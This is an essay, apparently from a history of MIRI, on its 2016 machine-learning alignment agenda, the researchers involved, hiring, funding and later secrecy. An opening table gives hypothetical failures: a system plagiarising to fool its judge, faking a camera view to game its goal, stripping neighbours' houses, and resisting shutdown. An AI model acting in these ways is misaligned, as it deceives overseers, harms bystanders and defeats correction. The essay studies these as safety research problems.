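| Informed oversight | A system rewarded for good stories plagiarises one, and the human judge can't tell |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Told to put food in a room, a system shows the camera a picture of a sandwich |
| Conservative concepts | Asked for screwdrivers, it makes minute ones because they are cheaper |
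| Impact measures | It builds a house out of materials stripped from the neighbours' houses |
| Mild optimization | Asked for 1,000 paperclips, it uses every resource it can get to make sure of the number |
| Averting instrumental incentives | It resists being switched off, because then it could not finish |

The four authors were Taylor, who led the programme, LaVictoire, Critch and Yudkowsky. All but Yudkowsky had an ML background. The models in Critch's thesis were hidden Markov models, a standard ML tool for sequences such as speech. Critch (2017) also mentions analysing recordings of brain activity, which comes close to ML practice. But Critch knew languages like OCaml and VBA well and had only some experience of Python, which most deep learning researchers used. Together the four knew a good deal about learning systems, but there is no sign that any of them had trained large networks.

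Taylor and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with many of the initial ideas, especially those on oversight and imitation, so the problems did not all come from the team's own training.

### A classifier that asks

The first problem in the table is a fair example of the work. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so it had learned to measure brightness. Sorting by tank type and sorting by brightness fitted the photographs equally well, and a safer system would have detected this and asked its makers which rule they meant.

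One existing approach is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. In the simplest version, the learner starts with a list of n possible rules, one of which is correct. It applies each remaining rule to a new photograph. If the rules all agree, it gives that answer, which must be right because the correct rule is among them. If they disagree, it gets the answer from a person, which eliminates at least one rule. The learner therefore needs a person's answer at most n − 1 times and never makes a mistake. With the tanks, the two rules would disagree on the first sunny photograph of an American tank, and the person's answer would eliminate the brightness rule.

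In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, Taylor explains why this doesn't solve the problem. The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is on the list, and the real world is too complicated for any list that fits inside a machine. Efficient methods also exist only for kinds of rule far simpler than a neural network.

Taylor was trying a different assumption. Call P(f) the probability that an ideally informed reasoner would give to a rule f, and Q(f) the probability the system actually gives it. Suppose that for some number k,

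Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f.

The system can then badly underestimate the chance that a rule is correct, but by no more than a factor of k. If k is 1,000 and the ideal reasoner thinks a rule has an even chance of being correct, the system must give it at least one chance in 2,000. Taylor asked whether such a system could do almost as well as one that knew P, and reported early results suggesting that, in at least some cases, it could do so while avoiding catastrophes.

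### Guarantees before experiments

This work is theory about learned systems. A researcher could do it with a whiteboard, as MIRI's logicians did theirs, although the ideas come from statistics rather than provability. In a review of its plans that August, MIRI (2016) described the goal as "formal models and theoretical tools" for AI that resembled current ML.

Most of the agenda's suggestions were for definitions, or for proofs about what a system could be relied on to do, but it also included a few possible experiments. Taylor and colleagues suggested building versions of Atari games with exploitable bugs, to find out which methods would make an agent score well without using the bugs. They also proposed applying current techniques to the screwdriver problem to see where they failed.

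*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the month before, covers some of the same ground, which makes the two papers unusually easy to compare. Taylor and colleagues said that the problem they called ambiguity identification was the same technical challenge as distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues proposed a test on noisy speech, while Taylor and colleagues wanted to know what guarantees were possible, such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They considered a method that produces a set of answers containing the right one about 95 per cent of the time, but judged it insufficient because a single error might be disastrous.

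That standard came from MIRI's belief that testing could not establish the safety of a very capable AI, and had very little to do with the four researchers' skills. LaVictoire had worked professionally in applied ML, and the team could easily have run a classifier on awkward data, which would have taken much less time than inventing a new framework for learning. The strong form of the skills explanation therefore fits this case poorly. A weaker form fits better, because Taylor's training clearly affected what the theory was about. Yudkowsky and Soares had thought about alignment for years, mostly without thinking about how to train learning systems using feedback, but Taylor told MIRI's supporters in the question session that October that it would be hard to think about alignment at all without doing so.

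The team's job description would have had the same effect. Taylor said that the ideal MIRI researcher takes "thorny philosophical problems" and breaks off parts to formalise mathematically. MIRI asked how one would achieve a result in principle, given unlimited computing power or extremely powerful ML systems, whereas most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that achieves it. An ML practitioner could contribute to MIRI's work, but their practical knowledge would be of limited use.

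At OpenAI, Christiano and his colleagues took the idea that people should judge an AI's actions and turned it into the 2017 experiments with pairs of video clips. MIRI researchers took a closely related idea and asked what kind of report a system should write to help its overseer. OpenAI had more computers and more people who could run experiments, but it also had a lower standard for what counted as progress on safety, so the comparison can't show whether the two groups worked differently because of their skills or their beliefs. It does suggest that the problems themselves did not force MIRI to work on theory.

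### The next hires

The two recruits who had yet to start in October 2016, Demski and Bárász, were both going to work mainly on agent foundations. Malo Bourgon, by then the chief operating officer, therefore hoped the next couple of hires would be "on the ML side". Ryan Carey, a data scientist, had already agreed to join as an assistant research fellow and work on the new agenda. Bourgon wanted people who could write well and quickly, and did not mention experience of training models.

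In March 2017 MIRI announced that it had hired its next research fellows, both from Google. Eisenstat had worked on deep learning there, and Marcello Herreshoff had gained an ML background in five years as a software engineer. Their backgrounds matched what Bourgon had hoped for, but Eisenstat was interested in the foundations of reasoning and agency, and Herreshoff in uncertainty about mathematical facts and the design of agents that reason about themselves. Herreshoff had a mathematics degree from Stanford and two honourable mentions in the Putnam competition, and had attended MIRI's first research workshop.

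Both men could do ML but went to MIRI to do something else. MIRI's later team page lists Eisenstat as still working on uncertainty in logic. Their choices count against the view that people do whatever they are trained for, although both had also trained in mathematics and might simply have preferred it. They also show that MIRI could recruit some people with ML experience, provided they already liked its kind of problem.

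### What became of the agenda

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, reported that senior staff now thought human-level AI would probably arrive sooner than they had expected, partly because AlphaGo had beaten top Go players without any major new idea. They also put more weight on scenarios in which it would resemble current ML, which would seem to favor the ML agenda.

Soares's ratings of MIRI's public research suggest the opposite. He rated each area from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), and most of the ML agenda fell under the last two areas in the table.

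| Area | 2015 progress | 2016 forecast | 2016 progress | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about logic, and agents that are part of the world they model | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors in an AI's goals | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what an AI should value | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two ML areas were the only ones to fall short of their 2016 forecasts. This was a harsh assessment of a programme that had existed only since May, and it rested on Soares's own judgment of his institute's work. The forecasts for 2017 reflected both how many hours people planned to spend on each area and how hard he thought it was, so a low forecast could mean that MIRI had lost interest or that the problems were difficult. Even Taylor was by then working with Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant on a mostly theoretical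 question, whether an idealised method of prediction could give rise to hostile agents inside itself.

By July, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Taylor and LaVictoire had left. Four full-time researchers had joined (Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen), and research priorities had shifted somewhat. Critch moved to Berkeley the same year. In a later CV, Critch sums up the MIRI years as work on reasoning with limited computing power and on games between programs that can read each other's code, the subject of the FairBot paper. That line doesn't mention the agenda that was supposed to take up most of Critch's time, which is odd, though one line on a CV can leave things out.

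MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes how the programme ended. MIRI had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and the people doing it had moved on, on good terms, to other projects. They may have left because the problems were too hard, or the work may have made little progress because only a handful of people spent less than a year on it before leaving. MIRI did not say why they left. It still called the problems highly important and said it returned to them regularly, so it had apparently not decided that ML was irrelevant.

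This was a poor test of how much skills mattered. The sample was only three people, and all of them left within about a year of the agenda's publication, so it is impossible to say what they would have done in five years.

### Money and engineers

MIRI had already begun a second attempt. In April 2017 it was advertising for software engineers to build prototypes and test safety ideas related to ML. It had not advertised for anything similar in its hiring notices up to 2015. In the summer of 2017 it ran trials in which participants trained to become research engineers, and it hired one of them.

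Lack of money had become a much weaker excuse. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, about 42 per cent of it in cryptocurrency, and spent just under $2.1 million. The difference would have paid about nine ML specialists $400,000 each for a year, though a careful institute would not have spent a windfall that way. In December MIRI (2017) told supporters that it wanted about ten more research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers and ideally with ML experience. It was generally willing to pay excellent applicants whatever they needed.

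The first engineers MIRI announced were Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics, on the abstract algebra behind a type of quantum computer, and had spent four years working on Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. Tarleton had been lead architect at Quixey, LaVictoire's old company, and had studied the consequences of different goal systems for AI at MIRI's first summer fellows programme. MIRI mentioned no ML experience for either. It called its pool of candidates very strong, so perhaps ML specialists did not apply, or perhaps MIRI preferred other candidates.

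### A person to read the papers

Later that December, MIRI advertised for someone to keep up with ML for everyone else there. The advertisement, *ML Living Library Opening*, is undated, but MIRI's blog lists it immediately after a post of 6 December 2017, and MIRI (2018) described the position as new in its January newsletter.

The person hired as the "living library" would read every interesting-looking paper on AI and ML, old or new, follow trends, and answer colleagues' questions. MIRI hoped for a commitment of several years and would consider people who first needed three months' training. Candidates should know the underlying mathematics and be able to program, which they could show, for instance, by having reproduced some published results, as Rahtz had. By January 2021 MIRI had stopped taking applications, and it did not say whether it had hired anyone.

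Two of the duties suggest that the rest of the team had limited experience with machine learning. The new person would report important developments without waiting for questions, because researchers who hadn't read the papers "often won't know the right questions to ask unprompted". They would also help engineers whose code wasn't working. MIRI's example was a colleague who had forgotten the pooling layer in an image-recognition network, the part that shrinks the image by summarising neighbouring points. Someone who built such networks regularly would rarely need a specialist to spot that mistake.

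So MIRI expected its engineers to work on neural networks without being experts in them, and its researchers not to follow the literature closely. It knew this and wanted to fix it, five months after Taylor's and LaVictoire's departures had made the problem worse. The advertisement doesn't prove that MIRI was ignorant of machine learning, since Eisenstat and Herreshoff were there, and even an ML laboratory struggles to keep up with thousands of papers. The type of post seems more telling. The person hired would provide ML knowledge to support research that others chose, as an engineer might advise a law firm.

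### Software without gradient descent

In November 2018 Soares explained that MIRI's engineers had begun building software to test the organisation's intuitions. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to gradient descent.

Gradient descent is the automatic procedure behind almost all deep learning. The program measures its error, works out how the error would change if each adjustable value changed slightly, and moves every value a little in the direction that reduces it. For a single value w, each step is

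w → w − η × (slope of the error at w),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the error is (w − 3)², so that the best value is 3. At w = 0 the slope is −6, and with η = 0.1 the program moves to 0.6. The next step takes it to 1.08, and so on towards 3. A large network does the same with millions or billions of values at once.

Gradient descent is guided only by the error, so it will keep any internal arrangement that scores well, whether or not anyone can understand it. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected only for passing on genes and produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. He feared that AI developers could likewise train a powerful system for one goal and get a system that pursued another. He thought that making current systems more robust would not help enough, because an AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque.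 MIRI therefore wanted methods as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It did not expect them to compete with ML in speed, or to classify images any time soon.

The work still reflected MIRI's old conviction that safety has to come from the ground up, but programmers were now involved. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory. Soares promised applicants clear feedback of the form "did my code type-check?" or "do we have a ..." An ML researcher would more naturally ask how a trained system does on data it hasn't seen.

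Applicants needed the ability of a very good Google programmer, but no doctorate, research experience or explicit ML background. Nor did they need "a 1-in-a-million test score", a change from the 2012 criteria. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician".

That remark bears on all three explanations. It implies that MIRI lacked other staff largely because of the work itself, since LessWrong was full of programmers whom MIRI had not known how to use. Recruitment was difficult, but partly because of MIRI itself. The remark also fits a version of the skills explanation in which the missing skill was management. People who are good at logic know how to direct other logicians, but may not see what to do with an engineer until someone has turned the problem into software.

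The ideas behind the new work came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom had a recorded ML background. Fallenstein had begun an earlier form of it about three years before, around the time Taylor arrived. If the skills that matter are those of the people who choose the direction, one would expect this group to pursue an alternative to gradient descent written in Haskell. On that reading, MIRI never fully tested the effect of adding machine learning skills, because it changed its staff more than its leaders. Taylor was the exception and led a programme, but it was also theoretical.

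### Hiring for taste

MIRI had chosen all these recruits partly for their taste in research. Soares said that it used to require an extremely close match with its own taste, and in 2018 it still wanted a fairly close one. Many of its staff were already drawn to foundational questions when they arrived. Some came from fundamental physics, and the programmers tended to be interested in type theory, formal logic or probability. So an ML engineer who joined MIRI and turned to logic was following a preference that MIRI had selected for, rather than using their ML skills. The result might have been quite different with ML practitioners who shared the worry about AI but had no special fondness for proofs.

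Outsiders cannot properly judge MIRI's later work because it published less of its research from early 2017, and in 2018 Soares announced that most new results would stay internal unless MIRI decided to release them. He worried that insights into safe optimisation might also help people build more powerful AI, and he found that researchers thought more freely in private. MIRI may have run more experiments with learned systems in those years than appear in its published papers, though Soares wrote that it was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks".

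Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to attract researchers and try out collaborations with them, because less of its work would be public. In 2016 MIRI had hoped that an ML agenda would draw more of the ML community into alignment research. By 2018 it was leaving outreach to others, and Soares recommended the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley as good places to work.
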